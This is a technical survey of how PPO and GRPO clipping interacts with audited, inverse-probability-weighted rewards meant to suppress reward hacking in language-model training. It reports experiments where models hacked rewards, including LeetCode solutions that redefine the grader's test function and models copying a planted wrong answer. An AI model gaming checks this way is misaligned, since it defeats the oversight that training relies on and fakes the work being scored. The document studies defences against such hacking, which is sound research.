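When the proxy reward penalises a good behaviour, a batch in which no audit catches it lowers its log-probability by 0.223, and a batch with a catch raises it by 0.182. The behaviour spreads on average only if the chance of no catch is below about 0.45, which requires it to appear in 80 outputs per batch, or 8%. Above that frequency it spreads and audits catch it more often, while below it the behaviour becomes rarer, audits catch it even less often, and it keeps declining. The same audit would therefore hold a common fault at around 6% but would usually let a good behaviour that starts at 1% die out. The unclipped gradient has neither threshold, because the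 average advantage has the right sign at every frequency.

### Experiments with unequal limits

Several groups have changed the upper and lower limits separately, but they scored every response, so no penalty or bonus carried an audit multiplier. Their results show how each limit affects training when positive and negative advantages are both common, but not what happens when one sample in a hundred has an advantage of 100.

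*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8. This lets a bonus raise a log-probability by 0.247, slightly more than the 0.223 by which a penalty can lower it. In the calculation above, the rise from 1% to 10% would then take 10 catches and about 42 batches, instead of 13 catches and 54 batches.

*CE-GPPO* (2025) tested the higher limit with GRPO on two models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a larger model. The training set had about 30,000 mathematics problems, and each run lasted up to 1,000 steps with eight responses per problem. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 increased average accuracy over five mathematics tests from 49.1% to 52.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 60.5% to 64.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model improved from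 40.3% to 48.7%, but the smaller one improved only from 28.1% to 28.4%.

In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed each clipping limit in turn while training the same 7-billion-parameter model. Raising the upper limit improved performance and slowed the decline in entropy. Lowering the lower limit, which lets penalties act for longer, reduced performance and made entropy collapse faster. They also found that samples with positive advantages were a minority and contributed less than half of the policy-gradient loss. They attribute this to the low success rate early in training and to long responses on hard problems, which often fail and supply many penalised tokens. They argue that raising the upper limit does not reduce the influence of these penalties, so they adjust both limits.

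Their method starts each update with clipping limits of 0.6 and 1.2. If tokens with positive advantages supply less than 40% of the loss, it raises the upper limit in small steps to as much as 3.0, and then the lower limit to as much as 0.9. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 87.1% on AIME 2024 and 80.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.6% and 78.8% when trained with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% and 62.5%, compared with 69.2% and 59.2% with GRPO.

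With audited rewards, this rule could work against the expert, though this is an inference from the algorithm that Xi and colleagues did not test. If one caught penalty dominates the loss, the share of positive tokens stays below 40%, and the method moves the limits to 0.9 and 3.0. The caught output then stops receiving gradient once its probability has fallen by a tenth within a batch, while uncaught faulty outputs keep theirs until their probability has tripled. If one caught bonus dominates, the limits stay at 0.6 and 1.2. The caught output then stops receiving gradient once its probability has risen by a fifth, while uncaught good outputs keep theirs until their probability has fallen by two fifths.

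To study how each limit affects entropy, Park and colleagues first gave a model random rewards, which carry no information about response quality. Entropy still fell with the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, because the upper limit lowered it more than the lower limit raised it. *CE-GPPO* found that the tokens outside the range are mostly improbable, which may explain these opposite effects. The upper limit stops the probability of some improbable tokens from rising, so the model stays concentrated on its usual choices, while the lower limit stops the probability of others from falling, so the model keeps alternatives it would otherwise lose.

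In a more controlled test with true rewards, Park and colleagues made one optimiser update, copied the model and the optimiser's state, and repeated the second update from that copy with different limits switched on. Adding the upper limit reduced entropy by about 0.0015, and adding the lower limit increased it by about 0.0006. Each effect had the same direction whether or not the other limit was on. Chen and colleagues found the same directions over whole training runs when they varied the limits with token probability. Entropy increased when improbable tokens had more room to rise in probability and decreased when they had more room to fall.

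Park and colleagues then removed one limit at a time while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three runs per setting. The model made 32 attempts at each problem from four mathematics tests. The table gives averages and standard deviations across runs.

| Limits | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
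| Upper limit only | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| Lower limit only | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit helped the model solve more problems at least once but hardly changed its average accuracy. Removing the lower limit reduced both measures, though by amounts comparable to the variation between runs. Across 15 combinations of limits tested on a smaller model, higher entropy was associated with more problems solved at least once but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

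Fan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without an upper limit. Training was normal for about 80 steps, then the gradient norm grew to 10¹³. Park and colleagues took their measurements at around 200 steps and reported no such failure, but they used a different model and different training data. An unlimited bonus therefore seems safe in some runs and not in others, even with ordinary advantages.

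Fan and colleagues also isolated the effect of unlimited penalties by comparing two versions of their training. Both replaced the ratio with the unclipped log-probability for positive advantages. The gradient norm stayed close to that of the ordinary method in the version that kept PPO's clipped ratio for negative advantages. Training became unstable within 25 steps when the unclipped log-probability was used for negative advantages too.

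The gradient formula that Chen and colleagues give may explain this. On the sampled token's own logit, the gradient of A · log π(a) is A · (1 − π(a)). This shrinks to zero as a bonus makes the token certain, but grows towards its full size, A, as a penalty makes the token impossible, so a penalty keeps lowering the logit of a token that is already very unlikely. PPO weakens this effect because its ratio r falls with the token's probability, and the gradient becomes zero once r drops below the lower clipping limit.

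## What have training runs with audited rewards shown?

Several groups have trained language models with rewards that a strong checker corrected on only some outputs. When the corrections carried enough weight, they usually stopped reward hacking. But most of these runs took only one or two optimiser steps per batch, so clipping was unlikely to take effect. The slowdown and reversal derived in the previous sections therefore remain largely untested.

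### Weighted verdicts without a clip

Wang ran the clearest test of the audit multiplier, training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to do arithmetic. Each prompt included a classmate's answer, which was right 30% of the time. The proxy reward gave equal weight to a learned estimate of correctness and a bonus for repeating the classmate's answer. A program that checked the arithmetic served as the expert. Each run generated 25,600 responses, and Wang ran each method with three seeds.

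| Reward | Share checked | Final accuracy | Responses repeating the classmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap reward only | 0 | 0.318 | 99.7% |
| Verdict replaces the cheap reward, no multiplier | 5% | 0.320 | 99.3% |
| Verdict divided by p, cheap reward left out | 5% | 0.975 | 31.7% |
| Spot-check reward | 5% | 0.965 | 32.2% |
| Spot-check reward, recalibrated and with targeted audits | 5% | 0.981 | 31.4% |
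| Verdict on every response | 100% | 0.982 | 31.5% |

Checking 5% of responses achieved almost nothing without a multiplier, but a similar number of verdicts with a multiplier of 20 brought accuracy close to that of full checking. Including the unaudited reward in the formula sped up learning but did not clearly improve the final result. Averaged over training, accuracy was 0.901 without the unaudited reward, 0.938 with it and 0.967 with full checking.

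Wang trained with the AdamW optimiser and RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Each of the 200 training steps used a new batch of 128 responses. The settings list a gradient norm cap of 1 but no number of epochs or clip range, and basic RLOO has no ratio to clip. A wrong answer copied from the classmate could receive a reward as low as −19 when audited, and no ratio limit would have reduced its effect.

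### One update per batch

Li and colleagues made the largest set of comparisons in the LeetCode and Countdown-Code environments. Only responses that pass the initial check can be hacks, so the team set the audit budget as a share of the responses that passed. Every run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its responses.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
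|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
| Parameters trained | Small added matrices (LoRA) | All |
| Responses per batch | 16 prompts × 16 | 32 prompts × 8 |
| Optimiser updates per batch | 1 | 2 |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Penalty for moving away from the reference model (KL term) | 0.001 | None |
| Learning rate | 0.0000175 | 0.000003 |
| Main audit budget | 33% of passes | 28% of passes |

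On LeetCode problems, a solution that hacks the reward defines its own version of the test function, which the routine grader runs. With one update per batch, the clip was essentially inactive.

Li and colleagues' preferred design audits whole groups of responses to the same prompt, starting with the groups that have the fewest passes, and gives every caught hack a fixed penalty, with no multiplier. The order matters because a pass gets a larger normalised advantage when fewer responses in its group pass. In a group of 16, an uncaught hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, but 0.97 if eight responses pass.

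At the main budget, this design nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three seeds. Late hacking, the share of hacks in the last ten steps, was 36% to 52% with audits of groups in random order and the same penalty, 46% to 56% with random audits of individual passes, and 53% in a run with no audits. The random designs had no multiplier to make up for the hacks they missed.

The runs with a budget of 10% of passes are a better test of weighting. Li and colleagues included a group-level correction from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, which picks groups at random and audits every pass in the chosen ones. It then sets each response's advantage to

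A_cheap + (A_full − A_cheap) / p,

where A_cheap comes from the cheap rewards and A_full from the rewards after the audit. In a group that escapes the audit, the advantages stay at A_cheap. Because the division comes after normalisation, the average over the audit draw equals the advantage under a full audit.

| Design at a 10% budget | Late hacking |
|---|---|
| Fewest passes first, penalty of −2.5 | 40.2% and 45.0% (two seeds) |
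| Fewest passes first, penalty of −11.5 | 7.9% |
| Fewest passes first, change in advantages multiplied by 3.1 | 0.04% |
| Random groups, change in advantages divided by 0.1 | 0.82% |

The heavier penalty reduced hacking only temporarily, because normalising by the group's standard deviation bounds advantages independently of any clipping. Hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, then rose to 10.2% by the end. When training continued with a fresh optimiser, it reached 44.9% within ten steps. Multiplying the change in advantages after normalisation avoided this bound and suppressed hacking, though Li and colleagues ran each such design with only one seed at this budget.

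The weights in the group-level correction were large. In a group of four hacks and twelve failures, for example, the formula gives each hack an advantage of +1.7 if the group is not audited and −31.9 if it is. With one update per batch, the correction suppressed hacking, as expected from the plain gradient. In the many-epoch model of the previous sections, auditing whole groups at p = 0.1 would encourage hacking.

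### Two updates per batch

In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues tested the spot-check formula directly, using advantages centred on the group mean but not divided by the standard deviation. The table compares held-out accuracy (accuracy on problems not used in training) with the fewest-passes-first design.

| Design | Late hacking | Held-out accuracy, in points | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting of single responses | Below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 lower | 3 |
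| Group-level correction, equal audit chances | 0.35% to 2.19% | 8.0 to 11.5 lower | 3 |
| Group-level correction, more audits where few responses pass | 0.27% | 1.2 lower | 1 |
| Random groups, no multiplier | 50.1% | 5.3 lower | 1 |
| Full audit | Below 2% | 2.1 higher to 2.2 lower | 3 |

The weighted corrections stopped most hacking, but the models solved fewer problems correctly. The fewest-passes-first design came within about two points of a full audit while using 28% as many verdicts.

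Unfinished answers do not explain the accuracy loss. Inverse-probability weighting left between 3% and 14% of held-out answers unfinished at the 2,048-token limit, but when Li and colleagues let the model continue them to 4,096 tokens, only 9 of 1,779 became correct. Dividing by the standard deviation does not explain the loss either. The fewest-passes-first design without this division beat inverse-probability weighting by 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two seeds tested.

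These runs gave caught hacks a target reward of −0.8, lower than the 0.2 for an ordinary failure. With inverse-probability weighting and a target of 0.2, late hacking was 14.7% in the one seed tested. If all the passes in a group are hacks and the auditor catches them all, a target of 0.2 makes every reward in the group equal. All advantages are then zero, so the group neither encourages nor discourages hacking. In LeetCode, even a full audit with the ordinary failure reward left late hacking at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three seeds.

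### Did clipping cause the accuracy loss?

The group-level correction did not detectably lower accuracy in LeetCode, where Li and colleagues made one update per batch, but it lowered accuracy by 8.0 to 11.5 points in Countdown-Code, where they made two. The clip could act only on the second update, so it might seem to have caused the drop.

The comparison can't establish this, because the runs also differ in task, fine-tuning method, KL term, learning rate and group size. Accuracy in LeetCode is also a poor measure of a correction's quality. Models trained there with random group audits hacked on about half of the held-out problems, yet their accuracy was within 1.5 points of that of models trained with the fewest-passes-first design. A correction could therefore have damaged learning without noticeably lowering accuracy.

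The results in Countdown-Code also do not look like the effects of clipping derived earlier. Clipping weakens the correction of caught hacks, so it should lead to more hacking. But inverse-probability weighting brought late hacking below 1% in all three seeds and instead reduced the accuracy of the model's answers.

The isolated-sample model can be used to estimate roughly how large the steps would have to be for a caught hack's own first update to take it past the lower clipping limit, though this estimate is derived here and is not a measurement from the runs. With one hack caught in a group of four hacks and four failures, the caught hack's advantage is about −5.75. An ordinary sample with an advantage of 1 would then have to move its log-probability by about 0.039 per visit, almost twenty times the step of 0.002 in the earlier examples. Updates on similar responses could still push some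 tokens past the limit sooner.

Li and colleagues' predictions also suggest, indirectly, that the clip did not often reverse corrections during the second update. For 39 runs across both environments, they added up the hacks' advantages at the starting model and used the sign of the total to predict whether hacking would disappear. Of the 11 Countdown-Code runs among them, ten ended as predicted, and the other finished at 2.19% hacking, just above the 2% threshold for success. The calculation leaves out the clip, so frequent reversals should have made more of these predictions fail. But none of the 11 runs weighted single responses by inverse probability, so this evidence covers only the other designs.

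Comparing designs within Countdown-Code narrows down the cause of the accuracy loss but does not settle it. On a given batch, the group-level correction has the same expected gradient as a full audit, but full auditing did not cause the loss. The loss must therefore come from how the random corrections affect training. Giving groups with few passes a higher chance of an audit recovered most of the lost accuracy, with the same clip range and two updates per batch.

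That change reduced the noise in the gradient, but it also reduced the multiplier on the groups where passes have the largest advantages. The improvement could come from less noise, less clipping, or a weaker effect from the cap on the gradient norm, which was 1 in both environments and can shorten a step that contains a large correction. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the randomness of the correction and the allocation of audits, but say they have not identified which part of the randomness is harmful.

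### Rare severe fines and frequent mild ones

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared audit probabilities when training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer general requests. A small learned model provided the usual reward, and the average of two larger reward models served as the expert reward. An audited response received the expert reward, minus a fine if the small model's reward exceeded the expert reward by more than a set tolerance. The fine rate was 1/p, where p is the audit probability, so the product of the two was always 1.

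Two independent AI judges then compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model:

| Audit probability | Fine rate | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 66.6% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 67.2% |
| 0.05 | 20 | About 71% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 71.4% |

Rare, severe fines hardly improved the answers, although they halved the share of the cheap reward's gain that the expert's reward did not support. The lowest advantage was −28.7 at p = 0.02, compared with −7.5 at p = 0.2 and −1.3 without audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few fined responses dominated each update.

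Clipping could produce the same ranking, because it removes more of the effect of a severe penalty than of a mild one. All the audit conditions used the same basic training setup, which was again RLOO, so the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The formula also differs from the spot-check reward in that it multiplies the fine by 1/p but not the expert's reward, so more frequent audits also increase the expert's share of the average reward. To measure how much that contributed, Wang and colleagues audited 5% of responses but imposed no fines. The model won 68.0% of comparisons, so the extra verdicts account for only part of the improvement at that audit rate.

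### When the correction has a fixed length

Moya and colleagues used audits to change the parameters directly, instead of changing the reward. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace six digits according to a table, producing a twelve-digit answer. The quick check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that ended in the correct two digits. Each run had 20 rounds with 16 responses per round.

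Before training, 30.5% of test responses were correct. Ordinary GRPO training raised the share that passed the simple check to 99.4%, but only 2.2% were correct. The correction moves the parameters in a direction that makes hacks less probable, after removing the part of that direction that would change the overall pass rate. The table shows averages over five seeds, with and without removing that part.

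| Share of passes audited | Correct, part removed | Correct, part kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 96.1% |

Removing that part made learning faster but did not improve the final results. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0% of responses to a separate set of prompts were correct, compared with 65.6% when that part was kept.

These runs used at most one optimiser step per batch and no probability ratio, so there was nothing to clip. They do not test the audit multiplier either. Moya and colleagues weight each caught hack by 1/p when estimating the correction's direction, but then scale the correction to the length of the optimiser's own step, or to a set minimum if that step is very short. Every caught hack has the same factor of 1/p, so the scaling cancels it exactly, and a batch with a caught hack gets a correction of the same length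 whether p is 0.25 or 0.01.

This resembles the shared-ratio model of clipping, where each catch also moves a behaviour by a fixed amount. The correction can work if most batches contain a catch. The auditor checked an average of 3.6 responses per batch at p = 0.25, which was enough, but at p = 0.01 it would check about three responses in an entire run, so most batches would get no correction.

The method worked less well when Li and colleagues adapted it to Countdown-Code. Late hacking rose to 64.8% when they removed the part that affects the pass rate, compared with 15.2% when they kept it, with one seed for each. The original version made the model collapse within one step when they trained all its parameters, so they had to change how the method measures directions.

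### PPO with several epochs

One set of experiments combined the spot-check reward with clipping and repeated passes over each batch, though not with a language model. Wang used PPO to train small recurrent networks in simulated corridors, where the agent sees a series of signals, walks on, and later chooses between two actions using what it remembers. Each batch had 512 episodes. PPO ran four epochs of four minibatches on each batch, for 16 gradient steps, with a clip range of 0.2.

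In the simplest corridor task, the right choice depended on one hidden event. PPO came close to the best possible policy in nine of ten randomly generated worlds when one episode in eight received a verdict, which meant a multiplier of 8. It did so in all ten worlds when every episode received a verdict, and in none when it trained on the unaudited reward alone.

The spot-check reward alone was not enough when the right choice depended on two or three hidden events. PPO also failed when every episode was checked, so the multiplier was not the main obstacle; the difficulty was learning what to remember. Wang's method used one verdict per ten episodes, with a multiplier of 10, but it also revealed the hidden events in a quarter of training episodes and used them to train the network's memory. It solved the two-event task in all ten worlds.

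These results show that PPO can learn from moderately weighted verdicts over four epochs, as the isolated-sample model predicts, but a multiplier of 100 would be a much harder test. The runs also used the network's estimate of the outcome in place of the proxy reward, so corrections became smaller as that estimate improved.

None of these studies, and no other published run found so far, varied the clip range or the number of epochs while training on audited rewards. Such a comparison would keep the task, model and audit probability fixed, vary those two settings, and record clipping separately for audited samples. It could take little compute, since Wang's 39 arithmetic runs took 14.7 GPU-hours in total.

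## Which changes to the clip let more of the audit weight through, and at what cost?

A trainer can loosen PPO's clip in several ways, but the clip protects training from extreme values, and the 1/p weight on an audited sample is extreme by design.

### The case for a cap

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured how often PPO's gradients take extreme values on eight simulated robotics tasks. Their main measure was kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. They reported its fourth root, which is about 1.31 for a normal distribution and larger when a few values lie far from the rest. The spot-check reward of the faulty program discussed earlier, which is +1 with probability 0.99 and −99 with probability 0.01, has a fourth root of kurtosis of 3.15.

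On the first gradient step after each new batch, extreme gradients became more common as training went on. They disappeared when the researchers divided each gradient by its advantage, so the advantages were the only cause. Most of the outliers were negative. On later steps, as the policy moved away from the one that generated the data, the ratios spread out and made the gradients even more extreme.

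Garg and colleagues then took gradients from PPO without clipping and added the clipping rules one at a time. Clipping offset most of the growth that came from the ratios, and they conclude that this is its main benefit. Without clipping, raising the number of epochs from 10 to 20 or 30 lowered rewards and made training unstable. But PPO's clip does not reduce outlying advantages.

They also tried two other remedies. The first caps large negative advantages at a threshold tuned for each task, which improved results on five of the eight tasks. The second replaces clipping with a robust average, which splits the samples into blocks, averages the gradients in each block and takes a kind of median of those averages. With this change, PPO came close to its usual performance on seven tasks. Both remedies suppress outliers as noise, but in a spot check the outlier is the correction. One caught output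 changes the average of only one block, so it would have little effect on a median over eight blocks.

### How much weight is worth keeping?

A short calculation, made here under simple assumptions, shows when a cap helps. Suppose n outputs share the same scoring error, D = Y − g, and the trainer estimates D from the audited ones. Each output contributes w · D with probability p, and nothing otherwise. At the full weight, w = 1/p, the average is right. At a lower ceiling the average is too small, but it varies less. The mean squared error, as a fraction of D², is

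(1 − pw)² + p(1 − p)w² / n.

The squared term on the left is the bias and the other term is the variance. For p = 0.01, this gives:

| Ceiling on the weight | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 100 (no cap) | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The best ceiling on the audit weight is n/(np + 1 − p), where n is the number of outputs and p is the probability of auditing each one. With p = 0.01, the ceiling is about 50 for 100 outputs, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000. When a batch contains only one audited example of a fault on average, halving that example's weight halves the error. With ten examples, the full weight is nearly optimal.

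Averaging over many batches reduces noise but not bias, so a cap that helps in one batch can hurt over a whole run. If the fault persists for a hundred batches with 100 examples each, the last column applies, and a cap of 25 gives more than fifty times the error of no cap. This comparison overstates the advantage of using the full weight, because the policy changes between batches and one very bad step can do damage that later batches do not undo.

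The update can also point in the wrong direction even when the squared error is small. With a ceiling of w, the faulty program's average reward is 1 − pw. If the baseline stays at 0.5, the program's average advantage is positive for any ceiling below 50, so training would still reinforce the fault.

### One update per batch

The simplest way to keep the full audit weight is to take one gradient step per batch, so that the clip never acts, but this requires more sampling. The earlier four-epoch example takes 16 gradient steps on 512 outputs, using minibatches of 128. Taking 16 steps on fresh batches of 128 requires 2,048 outputs, four times as many. At p = 0.01, it also requires about 20 verdicts instead of 5, although the extra verdicts add information that repeated passes over the same outputs cannot.

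A single epoch over the 512 outputs keeps most of the benefit without additional sampling, apart from the effect of updates on other samples.

Each step still needs a limit when every batch is fresh, because an audited sample can make even a single step overshoot. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of PPO that draws a new batch for every step and so needs no ratio. Its convergence proof still relies on a strong penalty for moving away from a recent policy, because this keeps the optimisation problem easy to solve, whether or not the trainer reuses samples.

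### A wider clip range

Widening the clip range lets an audited sample move further before it saturates, but the gain is less than proportional because log-probability rises only with the logarithm of the ratio. Widening the range from 0.2 to 10, a factor of 50, raises the upper limit on the log-ratio only from 0.18 to 2.4, a factor of 13.

The table applies the isolated-sample model from earlier to an audited bonus with an advantage of 100 and a step size of c = 0.002.

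| Clip range | Effective weight after 4 epochs | After 10 | After 20 | Ratio after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 30 | 15 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 11 |

A clip range ε of 1 or more removes the clip for penalties, because the lower limit, 1 − ε, is then zero or negative and a ratio cannot fall below zero.

DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model trained with GRPO, seems to have used a range of this size. BestHub's *How DeepSeek‑R1's Reinforcement Learning Redefined LLM Reasoning (Nature Cover Story)*, a secondary summary, lists its clip range as 10. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives the usual limits of 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so a range of 10 would put them at −9 and 11, and penalties would never saturate.

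How loose an upper limit of 11 is depends on whether the ratio covers the whole output or a single token. The supplement's formula uses one ratio for the whole output, without adjusting for length. If the code followed that formula, a 2,000-token response would reach the limit once its tokens had become about 0.12% more likely on average. If the code clipped each token separately, the limit would rarely take effect. The DeepSeek example therefore does not show that a very wide token-level range is safe. Its rewards also had no audit multiplier.

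Narrower ranges worked better in other tests. Wang and colleagues' simulated robots failed to learn at a range of 0.6. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) compared ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for a flow-based generative model, which turns noise into an output over a series of small steps. The model performed best on the test set at 0.2, so even a modest widening to 0.3 reduced performance.

A trainer can also widen the clip range only for the tokens it restricts most. *DCPO* relaxes the limits for tokens with a probability below 1/(1 + ε), which is 0.833 when ε is 0.2, and keeps the ordinary limits for more probable tokens. This would let an audited bonus raise the probability of improbable tokens further before clipping, but it would do little for a penalty on a fault the model already produces with near certainty.

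### Early stopping without a ratio clip

Sun and colleagues replace the ratio clip with a rule for when to stop reusing a batch. After each epoch, their method, Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), averages the distance of the ratios from 1 over the samples. If the average exceeds a threshold, which they set to 0.25, ESPO discards the batch and collects a new one.

Under this rule, no sample saturates on its own, so audited and ordinary samples stop moving at the same time. In the isolated-sample model, an audited sample keeps its full weight for as many epochs as the rule allows.

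However, the average gives little protection against one heavily weighted sample. In a batch of 512 samples, a single penalised sample can add at most 1/512, or 0.002, to the average, even if its probability falls to zero. A rewarded sample's ratio could reach 129 before the average passed 0.25, if nothing else in the batch moved. In a real network, such a large change would also move other outputs and probably trigger the stop, but ESPO checks the average only after a full epoch, when the step has already happened.

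The theory behind the rule also weakens as rewards grow. Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from an update. The bound subtracts a term proportional to the average distance of the ratios from 1 multiplied by the largest absolute advantage, so raising that advantage from 1 to 100 makes the term a hundred times as large. They treat the largest advantage as a constant because they normalise the advantages first. But normalising a large batch of the faulty program's outputs at p = 0.01 still leaves caught outputs with an advantage of about −10 and reduces the others to about 0.1.

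With ordinary rewards and five runs per task, ESPO clearly outperformed PPO on four robotics tasks, including Ant and Humanoid, and on three harder humanoid tasks from a different set. Adding a similar stopping rule to ordinary PPO also improved it on several tasks. Garg and colleagues found that PPO without a clip deteriorated over 20 or 30 epochs, but their runs had no stopping rule, so the results do not conflict. Performance depended heavily on the threshold, which nobody appears to have tuned for rare, heavily weighted rewards.

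### Clipping the ratio as a constant multiplier

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model from the company MiniMax, introduces a method called CISPO that limits the ratio without discarding the sample. It clips the ratio and then treats the result as a constant when it computes the gradient, which becomes

clip(r) · A · ∇log π(y).

In PPO, the ratio is the only part of a sample's term that depends on the current parameters, so the sample's gradient becomes zero once the clip replaces the ratio with a constant. CISPO's term also includes the log-probability, which still depends on the parameters after the ratio is clipped, so the sample contributes to the gradient on every pass.

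MiniMax developed CISPO after tracing poor results with GRPO to the clip. Words that often change the direction of reasoning, such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", had low probability under the starting model. Their ratios jumped at the first update, and clipping then excluded them from the rest of the 16 rounds of updates on each batch. Raising the clip's upper limit, as DAPO does, helped less. In a comparison on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps.

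*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax used an adapted version of CISPO for its next models. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms for language models.

CISPO suits audited samples mainly because its gradient is linear in the advantage. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that multiplying a group's advantages by a constant multiplies its CISPO gradient by the same constant. CISPO's multiplier depends only on the ratio, whereas PPO's rule for dropping a sample also depends on the sign of the advantage, which an audit can reverse. For any fixed set of ratios, the CISPO gradient averaged over the random choice of samples to audit therefore equals the gradient from a full audit. The equality is not exact over several epochs, because earlier gradient steps on an audited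 sample change its ratio.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes CISPO as a trade-off between bias and variance, since limiting the multiplier distorts the gradient but keeps improbable tokens from dominating it. Wu and Xu measured a similar trade-off when the software used for generation doesn't match the software used for training. Correcting the gradient with ratios clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2 reduced its bias from about 3% to between 0.05% and 0.15% for BF16, and from 11.4% to 5.5% for 8-bit weights. Their upper bound on the remaining bias is proportional to the largest absolute advantage, so an audit multiplier of 100 raises the bound about a hundredfold.

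CISPO does not preserve the weight of penalties and bonuses equally. MiniMax set no effective lower limit on the multiplier, so a penalty loses force as the output becomes less likely. With many small steps, the isolated-sample model gives a penalty of size A an effective weight of

log(1 + A · c · K) / log(1 + c · K)

after K epochs. At A = 100 and c = 0.002, this is about 74 after four epochs and 55 after ten. Under PPO with a range of 0.2, it would be about 28 and 11. A bonus keeps its full weight, or slightly more, because its multiplier rises until it reaches the upper limit.

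A trainer could set a minimum value for the multiplier so that penalties keep more of their weight. But the penalties would then keep lowering the probability of outputs that are already very unlikely. Fan and colleagues' unclipped penalties, equivalent to a multiplier fixed at 1, quickly made training unstable.

The drawback of CISPO is that its objective has no mechanism to stop a sample's updates once the ratio has moved too far. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the multiplier, an audited bonus of 100 would make an initially improbable output more than ten times as likely after ten epochs, whereas PPO would stop the increase at a ratio of 1.22. MiniMax's runs do not test this risk, since they normalised advantages within each group of responses. *MiniMax-M1* also gives a general formula with an optional mask that removes the gradient where PPO would. The mask stops the updates but also removes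 the extra weight that CISPO lets through.

### Softer boundaries and symmetric losses

Some methods change the boundary without removing it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO), which gives a token full weight at a ratio of 1 and smoothly reduces that weight as the ratio moves away from 1. An audited sample would keep some influence beyond the usual boundary, but its weight would fade earlier and faster than an ordinary sample's because its ratio moves further on each pass.

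Bounded Policy Optimization (BPO), the modified loss from Ao and colleagues described earlier, instead pulls a ratio back when it overshoots the target. The loss is equally steep on both sides of the target, so it pulls an audited sample's ratio back as strongly as it first pushed it.

With small steps, the sample's ratio settles at PPO's target, so no more weight gets through, but with large steps it may never settle. In the isolated-sample model with a bonus of 100 and c = 0.002, the ratio rises to 1.22 on the first visit, falls back to 1 on the second, and keeps alternating, so the expert's verdict has no effect after an even number of epochs. A decaying learning rate would shrink the oscillation.

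BPO also removes the overshoot that kept the expected change in the right direction for the first two visits at p = 0.01 in the earlier calculations. Its good results on robotics and mathematics therefore show that it optimises ordinary rewards stably, but not that it preserves audit weights.

### More audited samples, not more copies

Copying an audited output does not get around the clip. Suppose a trainer splits one sample with an advantage of 100 into ten copies with an advantage of 10 each. The copies have the same probabilities under the old and current policies, so they share one ratio. Their terms add up to the original term, and they reach the clip boundary together. Spreading the copies over different minibatches makes each step smaller, but the total movement still ends near the same boundary.

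Auditing more distinct outputs helps, because each can have its own ratio. In this example, the cheap tests reject 100 different good programs, whose probabilities we assume move independently. The table shows the audited programs after four epochs at c = 0.002 with a clip range of 0.2, using 1/p for the advantage.

| Audited samples | Advantage of each | Log-probability change of each | Total change | Total without a clip |
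|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1, copied ten times | 10 per copy | about 0.2, shared | about 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 10 distinct | 10 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With ten distinct samples, none reaches the clip boundary, so the clipping removes none of the correction. Their smaller weights also reduce the variance that the audit draw adds to each reward, from 99 to 9 times the squared scoring error. This requires ten times as many verdicts. If the programs are so similar that their ratios move together, the ten audits share part of one clip range, so the gain is smaller.

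### What a larger reward does to a sample guarantee

The theory of clipped PPO also depends on the size of the rewards. Huang and colleagues analyse a simplified version that combines the clip with a penalty for moving away from the latest policy. They find that clipping limits how large a batch must be, because an extreme ratio can no longer dominate the estimate. But clipping does not shrink the rewards that multiply those ratios. Garg and colleagues similarly found that it left outlying advantages in place.

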